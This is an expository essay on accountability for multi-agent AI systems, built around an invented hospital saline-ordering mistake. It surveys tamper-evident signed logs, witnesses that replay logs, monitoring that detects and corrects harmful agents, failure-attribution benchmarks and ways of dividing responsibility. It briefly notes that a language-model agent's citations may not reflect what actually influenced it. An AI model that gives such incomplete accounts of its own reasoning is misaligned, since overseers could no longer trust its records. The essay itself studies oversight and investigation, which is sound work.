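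Each identifier also needs to be linked to a named principal, in this case perhaps the hospital's head of supplies. Otherwise, the investigator could find the right program but have nobody to ask why its quantity field had no unit.

Next, the agent's software signs every message with a private key, a secret number that nobody else should have. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this text. The supplier could not then claim that the order was for 6,000 without producing a signed message with that figure. If the supplier's agent returns a signed receipt, the supplier cannot deny receiving the order either. However, a signature does not show that the figure was right, and anyone who steals the key can sign as the agent.

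Signatures would not stop the hospital from quietly deleting an embarrassing entry from its own log. To prevent this, each entry includes a hash of the one before. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from some data, and changing a single character of the data produces a completely different fingerprint. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007), which describes a system for networks of computers with different owners, computes it like this, where H is the hash function:

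hash of this entry = H(hash of previous entry, entry number, entry type, H(contents))

If the hospital alters entry 2, the hash of that entry and every later hash change, but the hospital could recalculate them all. *Traceable World State* (2026), which describes such a log for robots, therefore calls it tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof, and requires someone outside to hold a recent hash or signature. If the hospital sent the supplier its latest hash with each order, the supplier could prove that the hospital had later rewritten any entry up to that point.

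Finally, each message cites the messages that its sender acted on. The purchasing agent might have received 40 forecasts that morning, and timestamps would not show which one led to the order. Du and Chen treat a citation as an admission by the sender, which is better evidence than a connection an investigator infers. But it is still only the sender's account, and an agent built on a language model may cite only the forecast when an old email in its working memory also influenced the order.

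With all of this in place, an investigator could follow the figure 600 from the forecast to the supplier's warehouse. But the records would not explain the mistake unless somebody had also recorded the units, which no message contained. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Auditable Agents* that if a rule depends on a field that no entry records, nobody can decide from the log whether an agent broke the rule, however many events the log contains.

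### Measuring how much of the chain survives

Nian and colleagues also propose ways to measure a record's quality. Two of these measures concern the chain of responsibility for an action, which runs from the agent that acted back to the person or organisation that started the work. Attribution completeness is the share of actions for which an investigator can recover the whole chain. Attribution chain depth is the average length of the recovered chains, counting from the agent that acted and stopping at the first gap.

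In this invented log, the supplier's agent did not cite the order it acted on:

| Action | True chain | True length | Recovered length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast 600 | Forecasting agent, head of supplies | 2 | 2 |
| Place order | Purchasing agent, forecasting agent, head of supplies | 3 | 3 |
| Approve order | Checking agent, purchasing agent, forecasting agent, head of supplies | 4 | 4 |
| Release stock | Supplier's agent, purchasing agent, forecasting agent, head of supplies | 4 | 1 |

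Attribution completeness is 75%. Attribution chain depth is (2 + 3 + 4 + 1)/4 = 2.5, but would be 3.25 if nothing were missing.

The score is 75% even though the broken chain belongs to the release of stock, the action that filled the hospital's corridors. The measure counts all actions equally, so it would be sensible to report it separately for actions that spend money or move goods. Calculating either number also requires knowing the true chains. A tester who set up the system knows them, but after a real accident an investigator is still trying to find them out. The measures are therefore more useful for comparing systems before deployment.

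The same framework grades how well a record is protected. Level 0 has no protection, level 1 lets programs add entries but not change or delete them, level 2 links the entries by hashes, and level 3 adds signatures. Level 3 seems to add little delay. Nian and colleagues cite tests of Aegis, a program made by members of their own group. It checks each use of a tool before it happens and writes a signed, hash-linked record. In the tests it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. Aegis records which agent used the tool and in which session, but it captures only part of what the hospital would need most, the chain of agents that led to the request.

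Logs also need protection against tampering from the start, because signing a log later cannot show that nobody changed it earlier. If the logs are missing, an investigator may be able to recover some of the record from the agents' output. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a faint statistical signal in the words each agent generates, so that someone with the key can identify which agent wrote which passage. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly. In a harder test with all agent identifiers removed, agent-level attribution fell to between 21% and 25%, though other methods reached at most about 4%.

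### Computers that check one another

Networks of computers faced the same problem as the saline chain long before language models. *Practical accountability for distributed systems*, by Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, describes administrators who can each observe only their own machines and who may be business competitors reluctant to share information. The paper presents PeerReview, a system that lets these machines check one another without a central auditor.

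Every computer keeps a hash-linked log of what it has sent and received, and attaches a signed copy of its latest hash to each message. A few other computers act as its witnesses. From time to time, a witness fetches the log and runs the recorded inputs through its own copy of the software the computer is supposed to be running. If the outputs differ from those in the log, the witness has evidence of a fault that anyone else can verify.

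Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a computer with 10 units of storage to lend. It grants 8 units to one client while 5 are already on loan to another. Each grant looks valid to the client that receives it, so neither client can detect the fault alone. The lender could also keep two logs and show each client a different one. But both clients forward the signed hashes they received to the lender's witnesses, who ask for a single log that contains all of them. Replaying that log would show 13 units on loan when the lender has only 10. If the lender refuses to produce the log, it remains under suspicion.

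Suspicion is a separate verdict from exposure because a silent computer may just have a bad connection, and it can clear itself by answering. The system guarantees that if a computer breaks the rules in a way that affects a correct one, the correct computers will eventually expose or permanently suspect either that computer or an accomplice. It also guarantees that they will never expose a correct computer.

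This depends on several assumptions:

- Each computer has one identity, and nobody can forge a correct computer's signature or find two texts with the same hash.
- Messages between correct computers eventually arrive.
- Each computer is either correct itself or has at least one correct witness.
- Witnesses have a reference copy of the software.
- The software is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same outputs.

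Certainty also requires many messages, since their number grows with the square of the number of computers. Accepting a small risk greatly reduces that number because each computer needs fewer witnesses. In a network of 10,000 computers of which up to a tenth are faulty, each computer would need 1,000 witnesses to be certain of having a correct one. If the owners accept a one-in-a-thousand chance that some computer has only faulty witnesses, the formula in *PeerReview* gives 7. *TNIC* (2025) rebuilt the scheme on trusted network hardware, which can reduce the number of messages further.

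Replay cannot detect false information from outside, such as a weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. It also cannot detect conduct that follows the rules but defeats their purpose. In the saline case, for example, all four agents could have passed replay because each handled "quantity" exactly as its own software specified.

### When the same input gives different answers

The last assumption usually doesn't hold for AI agents. A language model typically picks each next word partly at random, so two runs with the same input can differ. Fixing the random choices helps, but Du and Chen found that exact replay also requires unchanged model weights and a server that handles one request at a time. Processing several requests together changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and the resulting rounding differences can change the output. A hospital that rents a model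 from an outside provider is unlikely to get a server to itself for every check.

On rented models, replay provides only statistical evidence. Suppose a witness reruns the purchasing agent 100 times, and it writes 600 in 97 runs and 6,000 in the other 3. A log entry of 6,000 would be surprising, but it would not prove that anybody altered the log.

A partial solution is to record the model's replies as outside inputs and replay only the ordinary software around the model. The witness can then confirm that the program sent the order the model's reply called for, but it can't confirm that the model gave that reply unless the provider signs replies too.

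### Watching for harmful patterns

Statistical evidence may be enough to show that a group of agents has begun to behave badly. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (Alqithami, 2025) proposes a method that monitors running agents for such changes and then corrects the agents that seem most responsible.

The designers supply a set of norms, such as a limit on how much of a shared resource an agent may take, along with normal levels of behaviour and an acceptable rate of false alarms. At each step, the software records a hash of what each agent observed, a hash of what it did, and its reward. It links two events if the earlier one helps predict the later one. When violations stay above their normal level, the software raises an alarm and divides responsibility using the paths of links from each agent's actions to the event. A path of n links counts for 0.8 to the power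 n, so if two agents share responsibility, one with a single path of one link and the other with a single path of three, they get 61% and 39%. The software can then lower an agent's reward, patch its decision rules or weaken its connections to other agents.

A longer version, *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS*, reports 87,480 simulated runs. The agents were simple programs trained by reinforcement learning, not language models. In one game, 10, 50 or 100 of them requested shares of a limited resource, and in the other they paid into a common fund. Up to a tenth of the agents were adversaries. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, the method reduced violations in 96% of the 324 combinations of settings, with a median reduction of 11.9% and almost no change in total welfare. When a tenth of the agents were adversaries, the method ranked a correct suspect first in 97% of the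 cases it scored.

The improvements were modest. With 50 agents in one version of the resource game, the violation rate fell from 0.75 to 0.63, whereas a fixed limit that blocked greedy requests brought it to zero. Almost all the benefit came from patching agents' decision rules, and alarms and reward penalties alone made hardly any difference. With 500 agents, violations fell by only 1.5%, or 4.1% when some agents were adversaries. The first version reported much less inequality, but the effect was mixed in the longer one.

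The simulation also left out the signatures, so it did not test whether the record would stay reliable if a participant were dishonest. Despite its name, the method is mostly control in Bovens's sense. Neither a penalised agent nor its principal has to explain anything, although a forum could later use the log to question the principal.

### Who keeps a shared log

Alqithami's design includes a shared ledger, but the hospital, the checking firm and the supplier would have to agree on who holds it. The purchasing platform is the obvious candidate. According to *A Formally Verified Protocol for Log Replication with Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2020), they would have to trust it to accept every valid entry, delete none, and show everyone the same log. Hashes make deletions easier to detect, but proving that the platform ignored an entry someone tried to submit is much harder. *Authenticated Append-only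 Skip Lists* adds that loosely connected systems often have no central authority whom all participants trust with the log.

Reid and colleagues recommend that each organisation sign the records of its own agents, with a shared identity system to link them. A signature would commit the organisation to its version of events, though it would not prove that an action happened. That could have been enough for the saline order. If the hospital's records contain a forecast of 600 bags and the supplier's contain a release of 600 cartons, anyone who compares them can see what went wrong. The agreement between the organisations would need to specify how long each must keep its records and who can demand them, because the hospital could not make this comparison if the supplier had lost its records.

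Alternatively, every participant can hold a full copy, and they can vote on each new entry. Suppose the hospital, the checking firm, the supplier and the platform hold the four copies, and an entry counts once three of them have signed it. Later, two conflicting versions of entry 212 turn up, each with three signatures. That makes six signatures from four participants, so at least two must have signed both:

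3 + 3 − 4 = 2

If the hospital, the firm and the platform signed one version, and the firm, the platform and the supplier signed the other, the firm and the platform have broken the rule against signing two versions. Their signatures prove it, so the parties don't need an auditor they all trust. Computer scientists call this accountable consensus. *CFT-Forensics* (2023) adds this general kind of accountability to Raft and Paxos, two standard protocols designed to handle crashes but not dishonest participants.

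The proof works only if nobody has stolen a key, the rules forbid signing both versions, and someone eventually compares them. It also catches only double-signing, so it would miss the error if all four participants honestly agreed on an entry that said "600" without a unit. For three organisations that already have a contract, separate signed records and an exchange of hashes are probably enough, and much simpler. Voting makes more sense for rivals who would not trust each other or a platform to keep the log.

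### Identities that other organisations can check

Signed records are of little use unless readers can identify the signer. Reid and colleagues consider this a solved technical problem within one organisation, because companies can add agents to the systems that already manage employees' identities and permissions. Between organisations, a contract can require a shared identity system, but suppliers of agent software may implement the standards differently, and no institution has clearly taken responsibility for making their implementations compatible.

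Agents that meet on the open internet have no contract to rely on. The technical standards for identifying them were already mature in August 2026, when Reid and colleagues published their findings. An agent can have a decentralised identifier, which is a name it can prove it controls without a central registry, and a verifiable credential, which is a signed statement about it, such as who owns it. But there was no issuer whose statements others would trust, and there still isn't. Reid and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt as a precedent. It solved the equivalent problem for secure web connections by automatically giving websites free certificates, and became nearly universal.

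Withdrawing a credential is difficult too. If the hospital dismisses an agent's operator, it has no reliable way to warn everyone who might still accept the agent's credential. Issuers can make credentials expire quickly, but this is awkward for agents that run for months. Payment companies have moved faster within their own networks. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and the banks on both sides of a purchase recognise that an agent, not the cardholder, made it.

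### Privacy and trade secrets

A complete record of what agents read and wrote would contain information that outsiders should not see. The hospital's forecasts may draw on patients' records, the checking firm's most valuable secret may be its instructions to its agent, and the supplier's log would reveal its prices and stock. Nian and colleagues accept that thorough records can conflict with laws such as the European Union's GDPR, which requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need. They suggest recording selectively, blacking out or encrypting sensitive parts, and sharing hashes instead of contents. But they have not established which of these methods would leave enough detail for an audit.

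The hospital could share only the hash of each entry, and show the entry to an arbitrator if there were a dispute. The arbitrator would recompute the hash to confirm that the entry was the original. But short entries are easy to guess. A rival supplier could hash every quantity from 1 to 10,000 and see which result matched, so the hospital should add a long random number to each entry before hashing it. Even then, the dates and senders of the entries would reveal how often the hospital orders and from whom.

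When a firm's instructions are trade secrets, checking them may require an auditor that can examine them without passing them on. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) proposes a protocol for this using trusted hardware, which shields data from the rest of the machine. One party asks a question, another holds the files, and a separate auditor inspects them. The design was tested in a formal model against a dishonest file holder who presents both a clean and a malicious version of the same file.

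The objection is strongest against recording everything an agent reads. It is much weaker against recording identities, signatures and links, and weaker still against disclosing particular entries after harm. To explain to the clinic why its saline was nine days late, the hospital would have to disclose that it wanted 600 bags and the supplier would have to disclose that it sent 600 cartons, but neither entry needs to contain a patient's name or a price.

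## Tracing a failure to its source and dividing responsibility for it

A complete record lists every step, whether or not it mattered, so an investigator would still have to work out which steps led to the harm. Software engineers call this failure attribution, and since 2025 they have been testing whether language models can do it. When several agents made a difference, someone may also want to divide responsibility among them, and there are exact measures for that.

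### Which step counts as the failure

Most research on AI agents uses the definition of a decisive error from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), by Shaokun Zhang, Ming Yin and colleagues. The decisive error is the earliest mistaken step whose correction would have made the run succeed, assuming that earlier steps stayed the same and later ones adapted. The agent that took this step counts as responsible for the failure.

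In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead look for the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. Suppose one agent invents a fact at step 5, and another agent, responsible for verifying facts, fails to catch it at step 7. Correcting step 5 would have prevented the failure, so step 5 is the decisive error in Zhang and colleagues' sense. But the system could still have recovered until step 7, so Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to the verifier.

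Which organisation has to explain the saline order could depend on the definition used. Under the earliest-correction definition, the hospital's agent is responsible, because adding a unit to the forecast would have prevented the order. Under the inevitability definition, the checking firm's agent would be responsible if the firm had agreed to catch such omissions. Taken literally, that definition might even make the supplier responsible, since its agent could have asked what "600" meant at any time before it released the stock. Chen and colleagues shift fault to a later agent only if checking was explicitly its job. That seems sensible, but it means an investigator has to know each agent's duties as well as its actions.

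*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) looks further back than the decisive error and marks a failure's origin, the earliest step at which the run went off course in a way that led to the failure. It is also hard to show in practice that a failure was inevitable. *Failure as a Process* (2026) calls an error unrecoverable only in the sense that nobody saw the agent recover from it.

### How often language models find the agent and the step

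Zhang and colleagues also created Who&When, the first benchmark for this task. It contains 184 logs of failed runs, and in each one human experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. Of these logs, 126 come from teams that a program called CaptainAgent assembled automatically, and 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team.

The simplest method is to give a language model the whole log and ask it which agent caused the failure and at which step. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method found the right agent in 61% of the automatically assembled teams but the right step in only 13%, compared with 19% for random guessing. Naming the agent is easier partly because there are few to choose from. Of the 121 automatically assembled teams used in *POIROT* (2026), 89 had three agents.

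Wang and colleagues did better with a method called CHIEF. A language model first divides the log into subtasks and draws a graph of which steps relied on which earlier results. It then writes an acceptance test for each subtask and works backwards from the failure, looking for subtasks, agents and steps that don't pass. Finally, it drops candidates that only carried forward an error made elsewhere, or whose error a later step corrected.

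*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also traces how later steps used earlier ones. In one example, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12. At step 16, another agent compared two rankings but overlooked the film *Demon Slayer*, which was in the table, and step 19 reported five shared films instead of six. DeFA traced the wrong count to step 16, as the human experts had.

An agent that makes a false claim may have introduced it or received it from an earlier step. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) therefore examines how each agent used what it received. In one log, code correctly identified Braintree and Honolulu as the two birthplaces of American presidents farthest from each other. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake reached the final answer. On five sets of logs, having a model examine these handoffs was 2 to 11 percentage points more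 accurate at finding the faulty step than giving the same model the whole log.

A more basic limitation is that the logs in Who&When contain what the agents wrote but not the instructions and messages they were given. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of the cases, a developer could not reliably attribute the failure from such a log. They collected 220 failed runs from three systems, recording each agent's inputs, instructions and tools, and kept working copies of the systems so that others could rerun them. A debugging agent that read these full records found the right agent in 66% of cases and the right step in 30%. Without the inputs and the information about how each system was set up, the figures fell to 54% and 17%.

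Early mistakes were especially hard to find in the Magentic-One runs. The debugging agent located 8% of the decisive steps that occurred in the first third of a run and 52% of those in the last third. This would be a problem in the saline case, where the unit was missing from the first message.

| Method | Tested by | Logs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model reads whole log | Wang and colleagues | Who&When, automatic teams | 61% | 13% |
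| Model reads whole log | Wang and colleagues | Who&When, hand-designed team | 50% | 5% |
| CHIEF | Wang and colleagues | Who&When, automatic teams | 77% | 52% |
| CHIEF | Wang and colleagues | Who&When, hand-designed team | 78% | 29% |
| DeFA | Deng and colleagues | All of Who&When | 72% | 53% |
| Debugging agent | Chen and colleagues | 220 full records | 66% | 30% |

The rows should not be read as a ranking, because the methods ran on different language models and logs. CHIEF was also given the correct answer to the original task in the tests behind its figures. Without that answer, it found the right step for 46% of the automatic teams instead of 52%.

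Scores are much higher when researchers create the failures themselves. *Who&When Pro* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying a successful run up to some step and then inserting one error. According to *ReCast* (2026), the researchers kept only the runs that failed after the error was inserted, so they knew the cause. On a sample of these runs, DeFA found the right agent in 85% of cases and the right step in 80%.

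Part of that success may come from clues that the inserted errors left. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple word-based classifier that judged each step on its own. In the two text-based systems that recorded the agents' reasoning, it found the faulty step in 95% to 100% of runs. In one of these systems, the recorded reasoning stopped after the inserted error, so picking the last step with reasoning would have been right 99.7% of the time. DeFA's 80% figure includes runs from both systems, but its 85% figure does not.

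Even the human labels are open to question. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts marked every step that contributed to failure in 289 logs, and they differed in up to about 60% of cases. One analyst might expect the agents to search the web first while another accepts that they start by writing code, so the two disagree about where the run went wrong. The paper argues that several attributions can be valid at once, and ranks steps by how many experts marked them. An investigator could ask several people to read the saline logs, and start with the steps that all of them mark.

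### Running the failure again

Most of these methods ask a language model to imagine what would have happened if a step had been different. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that this is not enough, because a reader of a finished log cannot tell a cause of the failure from something that merely accompanied it. They propose that investigators restore the system to its state just before the suspected cause took effect, change only that cause, and let the system continue from there.

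Restoring a system accurately is difficult, and comparing restored copies only with one another can miss errors. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools sometimes failed at random, and restored each state several times. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tool failures were rare, and in 20 when they were more common. The saved state had left out the environment's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original.

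Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, used restarts to measure how much each step mattered. They restarted failed programming runs from many points and counted how often the agent succeeded from each. A step's share of responsibility is the fall in the chance of success at that step, divided by the chance at the start. If investigators could rerun the saline chain in this way, they might get these invented results:

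| Restart point | Correct deliveries | Share of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Before the forecast | 60% | |
| After the forecast without a unit | 30% | 50% |
| After the purchasing agent copied it | 30% | 0% |
| After the checking agent approved it | 20% | 17% |
| After the supplier released the stock | 0% | 33% |

The chance of success falls most at the forecast, which Shen and colleagues would call the decisive step. The point of no return is the release of the stock. The shares add up to 100%. An investigator can report both points without choosing between the hospital's agent and the supplier's.

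Shen and colleagues asked four language models to find the first mistake in each of 47 failed runs, and only 7 of the 188 answers identified the decisive step. At about two-thirds of the steps the models picked, the agent's chance of success had not fallen. A human annotator with a software engineering background did little better. The researchers tested 10 of the annotator's choices, and the chance of success had not fallen at 5 of them. These runs involved single coding agents, so the results may not apply to teams of agents, but they are still a reason to doubt benchmarks whose correct answers come from people reading logs.

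Restarting runs is expensive because each failed run needed 331 restarts on average. It also requires access to every agent, and tests should not send real orders to a warehouse. The three organisations would therefore have to agree in advance to keep test copies of their agents for an investigator to run.

### Measures for dividing responsibility

Lawyers often begin with the but-for test, which treats an act as a cause of harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The test works well when every act was necessary for the harm. But if two people independently start fires and either fire alone would have burned down the house, each can truthfully say that the house would have burned without their fire.

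The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a more flexible measure in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). They count how many other things would have had to be different before an agent's act became decisive. If k is the smallest such number, then:

degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

An agent whose act could not have become decisive in any such way has degree 0.

Their example is an election with 11 voters. If the winner gets all 11 votes, no single voter could have changed the result. But if five voters had switched sides, the vote would have been 6 to 5, and each of the six remaining voters would have been decisive. So k is 5, and each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If the actual result was 6 to 5, each voter in the majority was decisive, so k is 0 and the degree is 1.

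These degrees add up to 11/6 in the unanimous vote and 6 in the close one. Because the total isn't fixed, nobody could use them directly to split a bill.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation, does give shares. Imagine adding the agents' acts one at a time, in every possible order. In each order, one act completes the harm. An agent's Shapley value is the fraction of orders in which its act is the one that does so. The general formula for agent i is:

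φᵢ = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)]

The sum runs over every group C of the other agents, including the empty group. Here n is the number of agents, |C| is the number in the group, and v(C) is 1 if the group's acts would be enough to cause the harm and 0 otherwise. The shares add up to 1 whenever all the acts together cause the harm. Agents with interchangeable roles get equal shares, and an agent that never makes a difference gets nothing. In the unanimous vote each voter gets 1/11, and in the close one each member of the majority gets 1/6.

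To apply these measures to the saline order, suppose an investigator takes the supplier's use of cartons as given and treats the missing unit as the forecasting agent's error and the approval as the checking agent's missed check. Either agent could have prevented the delivery by acting differently, so each has degree 1. The two acts can be considered in either sequence, and whichever comes second completes the harm, so each agent has a Shapley share of 1/2.

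Now suppose two copies of the purchasing agent each send a mistaken order, and either delivery alone would fill the hospital's stores. By the but-for test, neither copy caused the problem, which is absurd because nothing else did. Removing either order would make the other decisive, so k is 1 and each copy's degree of responsibility is 1/2. Each copy's Shapley share is also 1/2, because whichever order comes first is enough to fill the stores.

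The measures can also give unequal results. If one purchasing agent sends its mistaken order to two suppliers, and either delivery alone would do the harm, the purchasing agent's act is necessary but neither supplier's is. The three acts can be arranged in six sequences. The purchasing agent's act completes the harm in four of them, and each supplier's act does so in one.

| Case | Agent | But-for cause? | Degree | Shapley share |
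|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error and missed check | Forecasting agent | Yes | 1 | 1/2 |
| | Checking agent | Yes | 1 | 1/2 |
| Two sufficient orders | Each purchasing agent | No | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| One order to two suppliers | Purchasing agent | Yes | 1 | 2/3 |
| | Each supplier's agent | No | 1/2 | 1/6 |

Each agent's Shapley share is 1/2 in both of the first two cases, but one agent could have prevented the harm alone only in the first. The degree of responsibility reflects that difference, so it is more useful to a forum that wants to know who could have stopped the harm, while Shapley shares are more useful for dividing a fixed cost.

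Shapley shares also depend on how the investigator counts the agents. If the failure required mistakes by the forecasting, purchasing and checking agents, each agent's share is 1/3, so the hospital, which runs the first two, has a share of 2/3. If the hospital had used one program for both forecasting and purchasing, its share would have been 1/2. A company could therefore reduce its share by merging programs, without making anything safer. Counting each organisation as one participant would remove this loophole.

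### Dividing credit without running anything again

To calculate Shapley shares, an investigator needs to know what every group of agents would have done without the others. Three agents form seven groups, but 20 agents form more than a million, so rerunning the system for each group becomes impractical. In *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026) also object to reruns in principle, because removing an agent changes what the later agents read and so produces a different conversation. And if two agents supply the same crucial information, removing either one changes little, which makes both look unimportant, much as neither purchasing agent counts as a cause under the but-for test.

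Jiang and colleagues work from the original log alone. A language model starts with the parts of the final answer that earned points and traces each one back to its source. The software finds the smallest groups of agents that could have supported each part and calculates Shapley shares from those groups. In their example, agent B supplies the key evidence and agent E writes the answer from it. Agent C rewrites the same evidence, but E could have written the answer without the rewrite, so B and E each get half the credit and C gets none.

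*LongRCA Bench* (2026) describes an earlier method that also used Shapley values for this purpose, combining them with a search for the critical step. On 50 medical questions, which three agents answered by working on separate parts, the newer method needed about 14 calls to a language model per question, compared with 96 for the full calculation, which runs every group of agents. Its ranking of the agents also agreed with the full calculation better than a ranking based on removing agents one at a time did (0.81 against 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement).

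This conflicts with the view of Pakhomov and Nijkamp, who would not accept a causal claim based on a log alone. Each position is reasonable for a different question. Tracing text is a good way to find out which agents contributed to a successful answer. But someone investigating a harm usually needs to know what would have prevented it, and the log may contain little about that. A checking agent that approves an order without comment adds almost nothing to trace, even if one question from it would have stopped the delivery. Jiang and colleagues report errors in cases where several agents jointly failed to meet a requirement. They also found that an agent with a small share of the credit could still make the whole system fail if someone corrupted its output.

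### Why a causal share is not a share of blame

On Feinberg's account, blame requires fault as well as causation, and none of these measures includes fault. A Shapley share of 1/2 for the forecasting agent therefore does not mean that the hospital deserves half the blame. To assign blame, an investigator would also have to find out what the people behind the agents knew, what they had a duty to do, and whether they could have done otherwise.

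Chockler and Halpern account for what people know by defining a separate degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility a person should have expected to bear, given what they believed. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one rifle holds a live bullet and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. Before firing, each knew they had a one-in-ten chance of being the killer, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

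If an engineer at the hospital had thought there was a one-in-five chance that the supplier would read the number as cartons, the engineer's degree of blame for leaving out the unit would be 1/5. It would be zero for an engineer who had never considered the possibility, which seems too generous if the supplier's catalogue said "cartons of ten" on every page. Chockler and Halpern therefore allow the calculation to use what a person ought to have known, but someone has to decide what that was before applying the formula.

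An investigator who decides whom to include in the calculation has already made a judgement about duty. Suppose a nurse walked past a screen showing the order and could have reported it. The nurse's silence passes the but-for test and has degree 1, just like the missed check. Most people would still leave the nurse out, because checking orders was not the nurse's job. They would include the checking firm, although it could reply that it had agreed only to compare orders with forecasts. The exact fractions that the calculation produces can make it easy to forget that it depends on this earlier judgement.

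An agent may also have had no way to act correctly. If the checking agent had no access to the supplier's catalogue, it could not have discovered that saline came in cartons. The language model in DeFA must assess whether a correct alternative was feasible at each suspected step. This is a good precaution, but it only covers what the program could have done. The people who set up the checking agent could perhaps have asked for access to the catalogue, or at least warned the hospital that they didn't have it.

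A causal share still helps show whom to question first. But the questions have to go to people, since the forecasting agent has no duties of its own to neglect. One agent's share may lead to several people, such as the engineer who designed the form, the manager who approved it and the colleague who tested it on a single supplier. Courts that divide damages usually consider fault as well as causation.

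### When every part met its specification

Sometimes no agent made an error at all. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two booksellers on Amazon were asking more than a million dollars each for *The Making of a Fly*, a textbook on developmental biology. Each seller seemed to be using a program that set its price by looking at the other's. One charged 0.9983 times the other's price, presumably to be slightly cheaper. The other charged 1.270589 times its rival's price, perhaps planning to buy the rival's copy if a customer ordered one. After each had adjusted once, the price had risen by 27%:

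0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

Starting from $100, the price would pass $23 million after 52 rounds. The real price reached $23,698,655.93 before someone stepped in.

Both programs did what their owners wanted, and either would have been harmless if the other seller had kept its price fixed. The measures of responsibility still apply. Each program was necessary for the price rise, so each has degree 1 and a Shapley share of 1/2. But there is no decisive error in Zhang and colleagues' sense, because no step was mistaken. The price also rose a little at a time. Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in many programming runs, where the chance of success fell gradually over several steps and no single step accounted for half of the loss.

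Such failures can also happen inside one organisation. NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander in December 1999, and investigators concluded that the most likely cause was a false landing signal. When the legs unfolded high above the ground, their sensors could briefly register a touchdown. The software probably treated this signal as a landing and switched off the engines about 40 metres up. Nancy Leveson, who studies the safety of complex systems, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that neither the legs nor the software failed. Engineers knew that the legs could produce such signals, but the software requirements did not mention them.

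In multi-agent AI systems, poor coordination and system design seem to do about as much harm as the errors of individual models, according to a study of more than 1,600 logs reported in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026). Some of these failures involved agents that did not meet their specifications. The contradictory programming requests described earlier come close to a failure in which every agent meets its specification, because each agent could pass its own test while the combined program failed.

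The saline order may be another such case. If an auditor checked the handoffs one by one, as Guo and colleagues do, the purchasing agent would pass because it copied the forecast accurately. The supplier's agent read the order correctly by the supplier's convention but not by the hospital's. The auditor could not tell from the log which convention should have applied, and would have to look at what the organisations had agreed.

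The lander's investigators could look for whoever should have made sure the legs and the software worked together, because NASA was in charge of the whole mission. Nobody had that responsibility for the two booksellers, although Amazon could have capped prices. The hospital and the supplier had each signed the purchasing platform's terms, so an investigator might ask the platform's operator why it accepted an order that gave a quantity but no unit.

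## Who answers: the group, the developer or the deployer

An investigator who has traced the saline order through all four agents still needs someone to question, and a court may have to order someone to pay damages. Suppose that a patient at the clinic went without treatment during the nine days and suffered lasting kidney damage. The patient could seek answers or compensation from the hospital, the checking firm, the supplier, the purchasing platform or the companies that built the agents, and each of them could blame another. Some philosophers would also consider holding the group of agents itself responsible.

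### Can the group answer for itself?

The case for holding the group responsible rests on how people already treat organisations. In their book *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argued that a firm or a state can be an agent in its own right, with responsibility beyond that of its members. List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) extended the argument to AI. To count as an agent, an entity must represent how things are, have goals, and be able to act on its surroundings to pursue those goals.

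A group's representations may seem to be nothing more than its members' opinions added together, but formal results by List and Pettit show that a group with consistent views cannot always form them that way. Suppose a committee buys a scanner only if it is safe, accurate and affordable, and takes a majority vote on each question:

| | Safe? | Accurate? | Affordable? | Buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
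| Ana | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Committee | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The committee buys the scanner although every member thinks it should not. If the scanner then injures someone, no member can defend the purchase as their own judgement, so it makes sense to ask the committee to justify it.

Pettit uses the Herald of Free Enterprise to show what happens when the law looks only for guilty individuals. The ferry sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company, but no court held anyone responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm.

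List adds that an agent can be responsible only if it can make moral judgements and respond to them, has the information it needs to do so, and controls its choices. A dog has goals but doesn't meet these conditions. A company can meet them, partly because outsiders can challenge what it does through procedures such as ethics committees.

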